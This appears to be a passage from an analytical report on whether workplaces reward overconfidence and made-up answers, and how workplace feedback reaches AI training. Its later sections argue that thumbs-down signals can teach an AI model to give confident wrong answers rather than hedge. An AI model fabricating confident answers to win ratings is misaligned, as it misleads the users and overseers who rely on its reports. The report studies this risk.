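| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 17% |
| 9 | 50% | 6% |

The careful managers share only the cases in which the bold manager fails. If five of the ten candidates are bold, a bold one gets the job 97% of the time, because a careful manager wins only when all five fail (a chance of 1 in 32). A minimum standard has a similar effect even with two candidates. If the board requires at least €12 million for promotion, the careful manager can never qualify.

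The managers in this example are equally good, so the board learns nothing from their results. In a real company, good results are also some evidence of skill, so it is sensible to promote people for them.

Shareholders may even benefit from a chief executive's overconfidence. Goel and Thakor found that, up to a point, it raises the value of the firm if the executive is risk-averse. For example, a project might cost €10 million and return either €24 million or nothing, with equal probability, for an average gain of €2 million. A chief executive who wants an average gain of at least €3 million to accept that risk will turn it down. An equally risk-averse but overconfident one, who sees only half the risk, might want €1.5 million and will go ahead.

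Too much overconfidence reverses the benefit. The chief executive relies so heavily on a promising hunch that he invests in projects that lose money on average, and he spends too little on gathering more information. In the model, boards fire chief executives who are far too timid or far too confident.

The model is a theory about what could happen, but researchers sometimes cite it as evidence of what does happen. *The Cocksure Conundrum* (Ronay, Maddux and von Hippel, 2022) cites it when stating that chief executive appointments select for overconfidence.

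It also describes a different kind of reward from the one in the laboratory experiments. The manager's confidence affects what she invests in, and the board responds to real profits. Nobody in the model bluffs or even needs to speak, so a company could eliminate boasting and still fill its top jobs with overconfident people.

### Groups choosing their own leaders

Ordinary groups seem to make the mistake that Ronay's consultants may have made. In an experiment published in 2012, Reuben, Rey-Biel and colleagues had groups of MBA students pick leaders to compete against other groups' leaders on a series of calculations that all the students had done two years earlier. According to Kellogg Insight's *Braggarts Become Leaders* (2012), everyone on the winning team got a cash prize, so the groups had good reason to choose whoever was best at the calculations. They had five minutes to hear each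 member's case and decide.

The groups chose women about a third less often than the women's past scores warranted. Reuben and colleagues considered three explanations: men were more overconfident about how they had done, men were more willing to exaggerate to the group, or men reacted differently to money. They concluded that overconfidence was the main cause. Kellogg Insight's account emphasizes that men boasted more, but in the paper the men mostly believed what they claimed. Columbia Business School (2011) called this "honest overconfidence" and distinguished it from lying about past scores, which became more common as the reward for being chosen rose.

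Sapienza, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight that if everybody knows men overstate their scores, a man's claim of 5 should count as a 3, but that the groups discounted such claims very little. This experiment is stronger evidence than a rating scale because the groups made a real choice with their own money at stake. However, they chose a leader for only one short contest and couldn't look up the old scores.

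Ronay and colleagues also point to research on narcissism, which they describe as a conceptual cousin of overconfidence. They cite a meta-analysis by Grijalva and colleagues (2015), which found that narcissists were more likely to emerge as leaders, meaning that a group comes to treat them as leaders, even without a formal appointment. Other work suggests that their advantage is greatest when a team has just formed and its members don't yet know each other well. But narcissism involves much more than misjudging one's own knowledge, so this research is only loosely relevant to whether organizations promote people for being overconfident.

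### Where the confidence comes from

If employers do reward overconfidence, they also reward higher social class, which seems to be one source of it. *The Hidden Social Advantage* (Binns, 2020) describes four studies by Belmi, Neale and their colleagues. In the largest, 150,000 small business owners in Mexico who were applying for loans played a memory game during the loan officer's visit. Owners with more education and income more often predicted a better score than they got. Surveys of about 500 and 1,000 people, using an intelligence test and a trivia quiz, found the same pattern. People of higher class also cared more about their social rank, which fits the earlier finding that wanting status makes people overconfident.

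The fourth study added a mock job interview. Undergraduates from families earning more than $150,000 thought they had scored at the 60th percentile on a trivia test, when they had scored at the 48th. Observers of the interviews judged these overconfident students to be smarter and more hirable. An interviewer who prefers such candidates may therefore be favoring people from richer families without realizing it. As in the other interview studies, no real job was at stake.

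People can also pick up overconfidence from their colleagues. In *The social transmission of overconfidence* (2021), Cheng, Anderson, Tenney and their coauthors report six studies of overplacement, the tendency to overrate oneself relative to others. When the researchers randomly assigned people to work in pairs, partners became more alike in how much they overrated themselves. Watching an overconfident peer also made people more overconfident. There was good reason to expect the opposite, because people often become more deferential in response to a dominant person.

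The overconfidence people picked up from others lasted for days and carried over to other kinds of tasks. It also spread from one person to a second and then to a third, and participants didn't report noticing it. But people only picked it up from members of their own group.

This could make a few promotions matter a great deal. Suppose a department gets an overconfident new head. If her staff see her as one of their own, some will start to rate themselves more highly, and so will some of the people who work with them, even though nobody else has been hired or promoted. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is one reason people in some organizations are so much more confident than people in others. They mention a study in which people working in banking and trading were more overconfident about their knowledge of finance than students heading for the same careers. The workers may have learned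 overconfidence on the job, but it may also be that cautious people left or were never hired.

### What happens to real careers

The obvious test is to measure people's overconfidence early on and record who gets promoted. Very few researchers have done anything like this, and the two long-run studies that come closest suggest different answers.

One study linked overconfidence in adolescence to holding a "top job" at 42, a category that includes chief executives, lawyers, doctors and senior police officers. Men were 19% more likely than women to overrate their abilities, and 24% of men held such jobs, compared with 16% of women. The researchers, writing in PsyPost, believe theirs is one of the first studies to connect overconfidence in adolescence with careers in middle age. Such a study has to separate overconfidence from family background, because Belmi and colleagues found that the two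 are correlated. The study also doesn't show how people got these jobs, and overconfident teenagers may simply be more likely to apply to medical school, for example.

The other study, *Overconfidence and Preferences for Competition* (Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales, 2024), followed MBA graduates and found that a taste for competition helped only those who were not overconfident. Overconfident graduates who liked competing had lower pay, slower income growth and more career interruptions. An earlier version, *Taste for competition and the gender gap among young business professionals*, reports that competitive MBAs earned $15,000 (9.3%) more at graduation. Seven years later, a taste for competition was associated with 26% higher pay among those with little overconfidence and 19% lower pay among the highly overconfident.

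According to the 2024 article, bonuses at graduation were guaranteed and didn't depend on performance. Employers were paying for what they expected of these graduates, much as participants in the laboratory experiments chose a partner before seeing any scores. This may largely explain why the overconfident graduates lost ground only later, when employers could look at their performance. But the study measured pay and employment, so it doesn't show whether managers noticed the overconfidence or just saw poor results.

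Research on chief executives also covers real careers, but mostly begins after the promotion. Chief executives seldom take knowledge quizzes for researchers, so economists often infer overconfidence from how long they hold stock options in their own company. Because executives might keep options for other reasons, such as knowing that good news is coming, *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) compared this measure with detailed assessments of their personalities. Even a perfect measure taken after the promotion would not show whether the overconfidence came first, because having power can make people overconfident.

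### Checks on overconfidence, and its uses

There are good reasons to doubt that the laboratory results carry over fully to companies. Meikle, Tenney and Moore asked in a 2016 review whether overconfidence survives the checks and balances in organizations. Nobody contradicts a person answering a quiz alone, but a manager who wants to open a factory may have to convince a finance department, a board and a bank. If those people are independent and know the subject, they can catch an overconfident forecast. They are less useful if they all work for the same confident boss, given what Cheng and colleagues found.

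Some jobs correct overconfidence quickly. Studies have found little or no overconfidence among weather forecasters, professional oddsmakers and expert bridge players, who all get regular feedback on their judgments. Salespeople with monthly targets and programmers whose code has to pass tests also get regular feedback. A strategist, however, may wait five years to find out whether a plan worked, and may have left by then. Ronay, Maddux and von Hippel argue that mobility and weak accountability in modern organizations make overconfidence harder to keep in check.

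Employers can get some of that feedback before they hire. Belmi recommends giving every applicant for an accounting job the same accounting problem, instead of asking about a time when they did well. Ronay and colleagues similarly recommend exercises in which candidates have to demonstrate what they know. These tests make it more likely that someone finds out what a candidate knows before the candidate has gained anything from sounding sure.

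Employers may also have good reasons to want confidence. Ronay and colleagues review research suggesting that confident leaders take on more challenges, set harder goals and inspire people to work toward them. In one study they cite, of 290 public companies, appointing an overconfident chief executive was associated with a 25% to 35% rise in patents, weighted by citations. In another, of 394 large US firms, overconfident chief executives were 65% more likely to make decisions that destroyed value. A company that needs new products might reasonably accept that risk and reward boldness, while still wanting accurate figures from its analysts.

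Most of the people in these studies seem to have sincerely believed in themselves, which leaves a large gap in the case that workplaces reward confident fabrication. Ronay and colleagues checked this for their quiz by paying half of 127 students to match their confidence to their actual knowledge, and the payment made no significant difference. They argue that overconfidence works because it is sincere, since people who are pretending tend to give themselves away. If they are right, an employer could favor the overconfident and still punish bluffing. The consultants gave low scores to applicants they believed were overconfident, which suggests that some employers would at least try to punish bluffing.

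Except for the lies about past scores in the MBA experiment, the studies hardly examined claims that people made without a basis. Someone who is too sure of their answers about hens' eggs in a quiz may still be willing to tell a manager "I don't know". To find out whether promotion rewards fabrication, researchers would have to record what employees say when they don't have an answer, then compare how those who make one up and those who admit it fare over several rounds of promotion.

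## When people at work make up answers, and who believes them

The analyst who says "€2.4 billion" may know that she is guessing, and name a figure because the manager is waiting for one. She need not be overconfident to do this. Researchers have studied this behavior much less than overconfidence, and mostly under Frankfurt's term "bullshit."

### Being expected to have an opinion

In 2018 Petrocelli published two experiments on what makes people bullshit. In the first, 594 people online read that a man named Jim had pulled out of a city council race, and then listed five possible reasons. Petrocelli varied three things:

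- **Knowledge.** Half the participants had earlier read 13 facts about Jim, such as that he liked to be admired.
- **Obligation.** He told half of them that they didn't have to give any reasons.
- **Audience.** He told half of them that the judges scoring their answers knew Jim extremely well.

Participants then rated how much they had cared about evidence and established knowledge when writing their reasons. Petrocelli counted low concern as bullshitting, but never used that word with participants.

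*The results are in from the first study of what encourages and deters people* (Jarrett, 2018) reports that all three factors mattered. People bullshitted more if they knew nothing about Jim, if they had no explicit permission to stay silent, and if the judges weren't experts on him. But the last two effects depended on each other. In a passage of the paper quoted by Poynter (2018), Petrocelli concludes that people who don't expect to get away with bullshit easily seem willing to do it only if they feel obliged to give an opinion. Knowledgeable judges therefore deterred only the people who were free to say nothing.

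The earlier arithmetic of bluffing can explain this pattern. There, the honest alternative was worth zero. Now suppose that having no answer costs 2 units of reputation, because everyone expects one:

| Audience | Expected payoff of a bluff | Best choice if silence costs nothing | Best choice if silence costs 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlikely to expose it (*e* = 0.1) | +2.2 | Bluff | Bluff |
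| Likely to expose it (*e* = 0.5) | −1.0 | Stay silent | Bluff |

The numbers are invented, so they don't confirm anything. But they show why adding more experts may not help if the manager still treats "I don't know" as a failure. In the experiment, the only pressure to answer came from leaving out a sentence that said answers were optional. A direct question from a senior colleague probably puts much more pressure on people to answer.

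In the second experiment, 234 psychology students justified their views on affirmative action, nuclear weapons and capital punishment. One group was told nothing about who would read their answers. The others expected the reader to be a sociology professor with expertise in these issues. Depending on the group, the professor agreed with them, disagreed with them or hadn't revealed a position. Students bullshitted most when they hadn't been told about a reader or thought the professor agreed with them, and least when they expected disagreement. So a reader's expertise alone did little to deter bullshitting. The analyst may be careless with a large figure for the Polish market if her manager already believes the market is large, even though he knows the industry.

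Both experiments had people rate their own bullshitting, and Jarrett regrets the lack of an objective measure. Students who expected a hostile expert may have claimed to care more about evidence without doing so. Schley (2018) adds in *What Makes Us Okay With Bullshitting?* that the research didn't account for participants' cognitive abilities. The tasks also asked for opinions and guesses. Someone who lists a "possible reason" for Jim's decision isn't necessarily claiming to know it's true, so the experiments measured disregard for evidence more than confident fabrication.

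### Claiming to know things that don't exist

Researchers can measure unfounded claims more directly by asking people about things that nobody could know. Jerrim, Parker and Shure (2019), in *Bullshitters. Who Are They and What Do We Know about Their Lives?*, did this with data from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds' school skills. In 2012, students rated how well they knew 16 mathematical terms, from "never heard of it" to "know it well, understand the concept". Three were fake: "proper number", "subjunctive scaling" and "declarative fraction".

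The published version, *Overclaiming. An international investigation using PISA data* (2023), covers 40,550 students in nine English-speaking countries, counting the four parts of the United Kingdom separately. Many students claimed to know "proper number" but not the other two fake terms, perhaps because they misread it. Jerrim and colleagues therefore compared the quarter of students who claimed the most knowledge of the fake terms with the quarter who claimed the least, allowing for test results, sex, family background and school.

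Among otherwise similar students, those who overclaimed were more confident that they could do tasks such as calculating a car's petrol consumption. They were also more likely to say they persevered and were popular at school. Boys overclaimed more than girls. Students from better-off families overclaimed more than those from poorer ones, which fits Belmi's findings on class and overconfidence. Taylor & Francis' *Are US Teenagers More Likely Than Others to Exaggerate Their Math Abilities?* reports that students in North America overclaimed most and those in Ireland and Scotland least.

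In Inverse's *An Alarming Contributor to the Wage Gap?*, Shure said the students had no clear reason to pretend, since the survey was anonymous and their answers had no consequences for them. If so, some people claim knowledge they don't have even without a reward, and a company that stopped rewarding such claims would still see some of them.

Some students may instead have sincerely thought they remembered "declarative fraction" from a lesson. Others may tick the top box for everything, which would make them look knowledgeable, confident and popular. Comparing similar students doesn't rule this out. The students also reported their own popularity, so it isn't evidence that their classmates rewarded them.

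Littrell, Risko and Fugelsang (2020), in *The Bullshitting Frequency Scale*, developed a questionnaire on how often people bullshit. Adults with high scores tended to overclaim, but they had lower self-regard than others, as well as lower honesty and cognitive ability. This is another reason to distinguish unfounded claims from overconfidence.

### Listeners who are impressed by nonsense

A made-up answer helps the speaker only if it impresses somebody. In *The Corporate Bullshit Receptivity Scale* (2026), the psychologist Shane Littrell studied who is impressed by "corporate bullshit", his term for empty, confusing talk that uses business buzzwords misleadingly. The paper reports four studies with a total of 1,018 working adults in the United States and Canada.

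Littrell produced nonsense that sounded real by stripping quotations from Fortune 500 executives to their grammatical structure and filling the gaps at random with buzzwords from annual reports and industry publications. One result, which QOSHE's *New Research* (2026) quotes, was "actualize a renewed level of swim-lane credentialing on a vertical landscape."

In the first study, participants saw ten generated statements and ten real ones, and rated on a five-point scale how much "business savvy" each expressed. Chuniversiteit's *Corporate bullshit considered harmful* says Littrell dropped six statements from the analysis because participants couldn't tell real from generated. In the second study, only about 26% of participants thought the generated statements showed "a good amount" or "a great deal" of business savvy.

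People who were more impressed by corporate bullshit did worse on tests of analytic thinking and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. They also rated their supervisors as more trustworthy and visionary, found mission statements more inspiring, and bullshitted more themselves to impress or persuade others (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026, *New study finds link between receptivity to "corporate bullshit" and weaker leadership skills*).

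In the last two studies, participants also took a short multiple-choice test of how they would handle situations at work. People who were more receptive to the nonsense scored worse, and this receptivity was the only significant predictor of scores, according to Gizmodo's *Your Corporate Jargon–Loving Coworker Might Actually Be as Stupid as You Think*. A liking for real corporate language didn't predict scores, so the problem doesn't seem to be business talk in general. But a few multiple-choice questions are a weak measure of judgment, and Littrell has yet to compare receptivity with sales or performance ratings.

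Littrell suspects a cycle in which receptive employees help leaders who talk in buzzwords to rise. He told Lakeshore Public Media (*Study links falling for corporate buzzwords with poor decision-making*, 2026) that people use such language to impress colleagues and climb the corporate ladder faster. That may well be true, but the scale measures only how receptive an audience is and doesn't track promotions. Most employees don't choose their supervisors, and a high rating for a supervisor doesn't show that he speaks in buzzwords.

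The generated statements are also harder to check than the analyst's answer. Nobody can look up whether "swim-lane credentialing" is correct, so a speaker who uses such phrases keeps plausible deniability, which the analyst loses by naming a figure. A listener who falls for buzzwords might still ask where €2.4 billion came from.

### Empty talk as a condition of belonging

Littrell also found that workers who reported the most bullshit in their organizations tended to produce more of it themselves. They may be adapting to those around them, or people who are good at it may choose such workplaces.

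*Playing the Bullshit Game* (Spicer, 2020) argues for something like the first explanation. It treats bullshitting as a social practice through which people join a "speech community" (a group with a shared way of talking) and get things done in it. A new strategy consultant who insists on asking what "unlocking synergies" means may seem like an outsider, even if everyone else is equally unsure.

*A Theory of Bullshitting* (2021), a repost of part of Spicer's argument, names three characteristics of communities that encourage this:

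1. They contain many "conceptual entrepreneurs", people in the business of promoting ideas, who keep up the supply of bullshit.
2. They have "noisy ignorance", where people know little about a subject but talk about it anyway, which creates demand.
3. They have "permissive uncertainty", where nobody is sure what is true and people will entertain almost any claim, which creates the opportunity.

The second resembles the obligation in Petrocelli's first experiment, and the third resembles his uninformed audience. Spicer adds that members process each other's statements only shallowly, which preserves an appearance of agreement. If he is right, a listener who could expose a bluff may have reasons not to. The essay *Bullshit and Organization Studies* also discusses why people in organizations rarely call out bullshit they recognize. Petrocelli warned that calling it out may end the conversation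 without making it better informed.

Spicer's argument is theoretical and doesn't estimate how many workplaces are like this. Belonging to the group is a kind of reward, but it doesn't necessarily lead to a raise.

### Why it can pay to agree with the boss

Economists have a more precise account of how pay could discourage honesty. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models a firm that judges workers subjectively because it has no objective measure of their work. In the setup, as the blog post *Why Yes Men* explains it, a boss wants to know some number and has a rough estimate of it. A worker can get a better estimate with effort. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only reward the worker for coming close to the boss's own estimate.

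Suppose the analyst has now done her research and concludes that the market is worth €2.0 billion. Her bonus is €1,000 minus €1,000 times the square of the gap, in billions, between the figure she reports and her manager's estimate. She doesn't know his estimate but thinks it is equally likely to be €1.5 billion or €2.5 billion. Then he mentions that his estimate is €2.5 billion.

| Figure she reports | Average bonus before she hears his estimate | Bonus after she hears it |
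| --- | --- | --- |
| €2.0 billion (honest) | €750 | €750 |
| €2.25 billion | €688 | €938 |
| €2.5 billion | €500 | €1,000 |

Before the conversation in the corridor, she does best by reporting her own estimate honestly. It is also her best guess at the manager's estimate, and better research improves that guess, so the bonus gives her a reason to work. After the conversation, she earns most by repeating his figure, which takes no research. The manager hears his own estimate back and may take it as confirmation. In practice, she would often have only a hint of what he thinks and would move her figure part of the way towards his.

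The firm could pay a flat salary, which removes her reason to copy him but also her reason to do the research. Prendergast shows that firms may still do better without incentive pay, because a flat salary preserves honesty. He also finds that the desire to conform is likely to make firms centralize decisions more, which makes sense if the reports reaching the top contain less independent information.

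Prendergast's model rewards a worker for agreeing with her manager, not for confidence. If the manager thought the market was impossible to estimate, the worker would do best to say so too. Unlike someone who fabricates, who has no adequate basis for an answer, a yes man may also know the right answer and hold it back. But the model shows how a sensible bonus can penalize accuracy when nobody checks the facts, even if the manager wants the truth.

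### Admitting "I don't know"

Surveys suggest that many workers would rather pretend to know something than admit they don't. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI makes it harder for workers to admit 'I don't know'* (November 2026) described a survey of 10,417 working adults in the United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, the European Union and Latin America. Of those surveyed, 56% felt AI made it "riskier" to admit not knowing something at work. The share was 71% among workers aged 18 to 29 and 44% among those aged 45 and over. Of all respondents, 37% said they had pretended to know something at work in the previous six months.

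The survey described in *Over 50% of workers say AI makes them look more experienced than they are* (Mealha, 2026) came from Use.ai, which sells a subscription to several AI models. The company benefits if people think they need to consult AI before speaking. Its survey also found that 49% felt their managers and colleagues expected them to have asked AI first.

The wording limits what we can conclude from these figures. "Riskier" describes how people feel things have changed, not what happened to those who admitted ignorance. "Pretending to know something" could mean anything from nodding at an unfamiliar acronym to inventing a market figure.

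Other surveys cover AI skills specifically. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) reports that 28.3% of 2,037 US workers surveyed for the software company WalkMe admitted having faked knowledge of AI in a meeting, down from 45.2% the year before. In another survey, of 1,500 full-time US workers, 63% said they had exaggerated or lied about their AI skills to appear more capable, and 64% said their employer had never tried to verify their claims, according to Miami Herald's *The AI skills bubble*.

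The gap between 28% and 63% probably comes mostly from the questions, since exaggerating one's skills covers far more than pretending in a meeting. None of these figures should be used as the rate at which employees make up answers.

### What encourages fabrication, and whether it pays

In the best experimental evidence, people make more unfounded claims when they feel obliged to answer and know little about the subject. Such claims are easier to make to an audience that is uninformed or already agrees with them. Spicer's theory adds another cause, working in a place where such talk is part of fitting in, and Prendergast's model adds pay that depends on matching the boss's view.

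People are less likely to make up answers when they know the subject, have permission not to answer, or expect a well-informed critic. Permission may matter most, because in Petrocelli's first experiment the knowledgeable judges had little effect without it. In *Liking corporate BS may be a sign you're bad at decision-making*, Munis (2026) reports that Littrell recommends companies reward clear communication and questions in performance reviews. That could make it less risky to say "I don't know", although Littrell's studies didn't test this.

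None of these studies shows that making up answers earns anyone higher pay or rank. Littrell's studies come closest, since they show that some employees admire empty talk, but he didn't follow anyone's career. The promotion studies mostly measured overconfidence rather than fabrication. So it is plausible but unproven that workplaces reward confident fabrication. There is better evidence that workplaces can pressure people to answer when they don't know.

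## Which workplace feedback reaches AI training, and what the raters can check

AI can learn from an office's judgments only if they end up in training data. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all say they won't train their general models on what business customers type, or on the answers those customers receive, without permission, but their rules for feedback buttons differ. The rules are in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, and the privacy pages that Google and Microsoft publish for business customers.

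| Company | Trains on business content by default? | Trains on business users' thumbs up or down? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | No | It may, unless the customer switches the buttons off |
| OpenAI | No | Not stated for ChatGPT Enterprise; customers who build on its models can opt in by giving feedback |
| Google | No | No, for the models behind its Workspace office products |
| Microsoft | No | No, for the large general models that Copilot runs on |

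Anthropic's exception is the widest. When an employee clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, without the user or customer IDs, and may train on it. The analyst could send a conversation about refrigerated warehousing into training with one click, even if her employer had never agreed to share anything else. Businesses can also volunteer their data through a Development Partner Program, under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*.

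Microsoft uses feedback to "improve" Copilot, which could include training smaller components, though the company doesn't say so. These policies describe what the companies allow themselves to do, and a company whose policy allows training on clicks might use very few of them.

Workplace feedback probably reaches training more often through employees' personal accounts. Almost half of employees surveyed by the University of Melbourne and KPMG admitted breaking their employer's rules on AI use, for example by uploading sensitive company information to public tools, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*. OpenAI may train on individuals' conversations unless they opt out. Even after they opt out, giving a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down lets OpenAI use the whole conversation. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* gives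 aggregated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an example of what the consumer version of Copilot can learn from.

An employee who uses a personal account for work still has the same manager and the same deadline, so her feedback may reflect her workplace's preferences. It is mixed with other people's feedback on recipes and holiday plans, and nobody outside the AI companies knows what share comes from work.

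### Who judges, and when

Clicks are only one way to record what people think of an answer. Here are six, with what the person judging has usually seen by then:

| Signal | Who judges | When | What they have seen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison of two answers | A professional hired for the task | During a rating session | Both answers, and whatever they had time to look up |
| Thumbs up or down | The user | Usually soon after reading | The answer, but rarely its consequences |
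| Edit to a draft | The user | Before passing the draft on | Whatever struck them as wrong or unsuitable |
| Accepted or rejected code | A programmer | As the suggestion appears | A few lines, usually before running them |
| Resolved support ticket | A customer or support agent | When the case closes | Whether the customer still complains |
| Ratings for a company's own model | Whomever the company chooses | Whenever it chooses | Possibly the outcome, months later |

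Comparisons by hired professionals are the feedback most certain to reach training, since developers pay for them for that purpose. Lambert noted that such workforces supply the data for the most popular models. But these raters don't work for the analyst's manager. A former consultant might keep an old employer's preference for crisp figures or might gladly drop it.

Raters also work under pressure. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union-backed report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity on US data workers, lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among their working conditions. If a rater has five minutes for an answer that makes twelve factual claims, that leaves 25 seconds to read and check each claim, so the rater may check almost none of them even with a search engine open.

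OpenAI also added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward when it trained an update of GPT-4o in 2025. When someone clicks a thumb in Copilot, Microsoft collects only whether it was up or down unless the person also presses "Submit", and a company's IT department can block the collection of content samples. A developer who has a thumbs-down but no text can't tell whether the user objected to a wrong figure, a hedge or the length of the answer.

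Google lets Workspace users choose a reason for their feedback, such as "not factually correct". That label would help separate errors from unwelcome caveats, but Google doesn't train the models behind Workspace on it.

An edit contains more information because it shows what the user wanted instead, but it doesn't show why. Suppose the assistant drafts "about €2.4 billion, though estimates vary widely" and the analyst deletes the caveat. She may have checked the figure and found that the estimates agree. She may also have run out of room on the slide, or have a manager who hates caveats. In all three cases, a model trained on the edit would learn to leave out the caveat.

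There is little public documentation of training on edits. Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet* says the company may use accepted and rejected spelling suggestions, anonymized or aggregated, to improve its features, but spelling suggestions are very different from market estimates.

### Training on accepted code

The best-documented case of AI learning from everyday work is in programming. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes how the company behind the coding tool Cursor trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The company deploys a version of the model, records which suggestions programmers accept, and uses those records to train the next version.

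A simplified version of the reward gives the model 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and zero for suggesting nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

So the model does best by staying silent whenever *p* is below 25%, and it learns this form of abstention only from people's ordinary behavior at work. A thumbs button has no such rule for "I don't know", because users rate that response like any other answer.

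But *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts the code, and accepted code can still be wrong. Suppose programmers accept 60% of one kind of suggestion, and half of the accepted ones contain a bug that appears a week later. The expected reward is 0.35, so the model should keep making these suggestions. If the company counted only the accepted suggestions that turned out to be sound, *p* would be 30% and the expected reward would be 0.05. Tests can expose some bugs within minutes, so this problem is easier to fix in code than in market research. It is also unclear how much of Cursor's data came from business customers.

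### Tickets and private models

Developers can train AI on results as well as first impressions. A resolved ticket looks like better evidence than a click, because the customer has usually tried the advice. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied a support assistant that its developer had trained on past conversations and data on outcomes, such as whether the problem was resolved and how long the call took.

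Many support systems count a case as resolved when the customer stops replying, but she may stop because the advice worked, because she gave up, or because she believed a false answer. If an assistant confidently tells her that her warranty has expired when it hasn't, she may never find out. An honest "I'm not sure, let me pass you to a colleague" keeps the case open and makes the call longer.

A company can also tune a model for its own use. Under OpenAI's terms for business customers, custom models belong to the customer and nobody else can use them. This is the most direct way workplace feedback could teach a model to fabricate confidently, since nobody else's ratings would dilute those of the company's staff. It is also the most contained, because whatever the model learns stays in that company.

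Such a company has an advantage over the big developers because it can wait to see what happened. If it records the assistant's sales forecasts in January, it can score them against the accounts in December. It could get ratings eleven months sooner by asking the head of sales which forecasts read best, but those ratings wouldn't measure accuracy.

### When hedges collect more dislikes than errors

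A correct hedge and a useless one can look identical when an employee rates them. Suppose an assistant estimates a market's size as "between one and four billion; published estimates disagree". That is as good an answer as anyone could give if the estimates do disagree, but a poor one if the assistant failed to find a reliable trade report that gives €1.9 billion. An employee who doesn't know the market can't tell which answer she has received, but she can see that she didn't get a single figure.

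A confident error, by contrast, looks like success until somebody checks it. Such errors can distort the feedback record even if every user rates answers honestly. Suppose an assistant gives 200 hedged answers, and users dislike 25% of them. It also gives 100 confident but wrong answers, and users notice and dislike 20% of those.

| Type of answer | Number | Dislikes | Dislike rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
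| Hedged | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Confident and wrong | 100 | 20 | 20% |

Hedged answers receive 50 of the 70 dislikes, and they are also disliked at a higher rate. A developer who took the clicks at face value would conclude that users mind doubt more than false claims.

The 20% figure is plausible. It would result if users checked half of the wrong answers, found the error in 80% of those, and clicked in half of the cases where they found it (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2). By contrast, users can dislike a hedged answer without checking it.

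The comparison makes hedging look better than it is, because some guesses will be right. If users never dislike correct guesses, the dislike rate for guessing is the chance that a guess is wrong multiplied by the share of wrong guesses that users catch and dislike. Guessing draws fewer dislikes than hedging as long as that product is below 25%.

| Chance that a guess is wrong | Dislike rate for guesses if users catch 20% of errors | Share they must catch before guessing does worse than hedging |
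| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 20% | More than 25% |
| 60% | 12% | More than 42% |
| 25% | 5% | Not even 100% is enough |

In the middle row, more checking alone wouldn't solve the problem. If users checked every answer but still found 80% of the errors and reported half of those, they would report 40% of all errors, short of the 42% needed. The developer would also have to get users to report more of the errors they find.

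These numbers are invented, and real training is more complicated. Developers can also count likes, and a professional comparing two answers may notice that they conflict and look up which is right. The result also depends on how often people really dislike hedges, which experiments on raters would need to measure. The example only shows that training on dislikes can favor fabrication even if nobody prefers it.

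### How often employees check

The share of errors users catch depends first on how often they check AI output, and surveys give only a rough idea of that. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in the winter of 2024–25 (Desmarais, 2025). According to Melbourne Business School, 66% of employees said they had used AI output at work without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI. But the 66% includes people who skipped the check only once as well as people who never check.

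In Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report*, 40% said they reviewed AI output every time, and 35% said they did so rarely or only occasionally. Resume Now, which sells a résumé builder, surveyed 1,012 employed US adults in December 2025, and 42% of them had not used AI at work, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026). The 40% and 35% add up to 75%, which is more than the 58% who had used it, so either these are shares of users only, or people who don't use AI at work also answered the question.

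Even clean figures of this kind would describe workers, but the verification rate is the share of answers that workers check. Suppose the 40% check every answer, the 35% check one in five, and the remaining 25% check half. If everyone asks the same number of questions, workers check about 60% of answers. If the 35% ask four times as many questions as the others, the rate falls to 39%. A survey can't distinguish these cases, but a company could estimate the rate more closely by logging whether employees opened the cited sources.

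UK staff in a vendor's survey covered by Onrec estimated that they spent 2 hours 41 minutes a week using AI and 2 hours 30 minutes checking or redoing its work. In the survey, 51% found validating AI's work frustrating, and 30% reported "AI blindness", meaning that they lost perspective on its quality after repeated prompts and inconsistent answers. Workers may therefore miss errors even when they spend a lot of time checking.

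Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering, explains that checking is hard because someone checking a memo doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like, whereas the writer usually knows when the memo is done. The difficulty depends on the task. Running a test on a piece of code may take seconds, while checking a market estimate can take as long as making one. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, therefore goes too far in taking Feigh's argument as evidence that AI isn't worth the trouble at work.

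People also seem to check AI output less when they trust the AI more. In a 2025 Microsoft Research study described by Atlassian, 319 knowledge workers answered questions about 936 occasions when they had used AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output. These were self-reports, and some workers may have had good reason to trust the AI, for instance because they used it for simple jobs.

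Senior people report more of this trust. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) covers an August 2026 survey of 5,002 US office workers who use AI, conducted by Charter, a workplace research and media company. In the survey, 32.8% of executives and 34.8% of managers said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of staff who manage nobody. Brian Elliott, who co-wrote the survey report, said that executives are under pressure to answer many questions quickly, and that AI can help those who feel they have to fake it to look smart. That pressure resembles the obligation to have an opinion in Petrocelli's experiments. The survey didn't measure whether executives follow the AI's advice or check it first.

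### Invented references in a finished report

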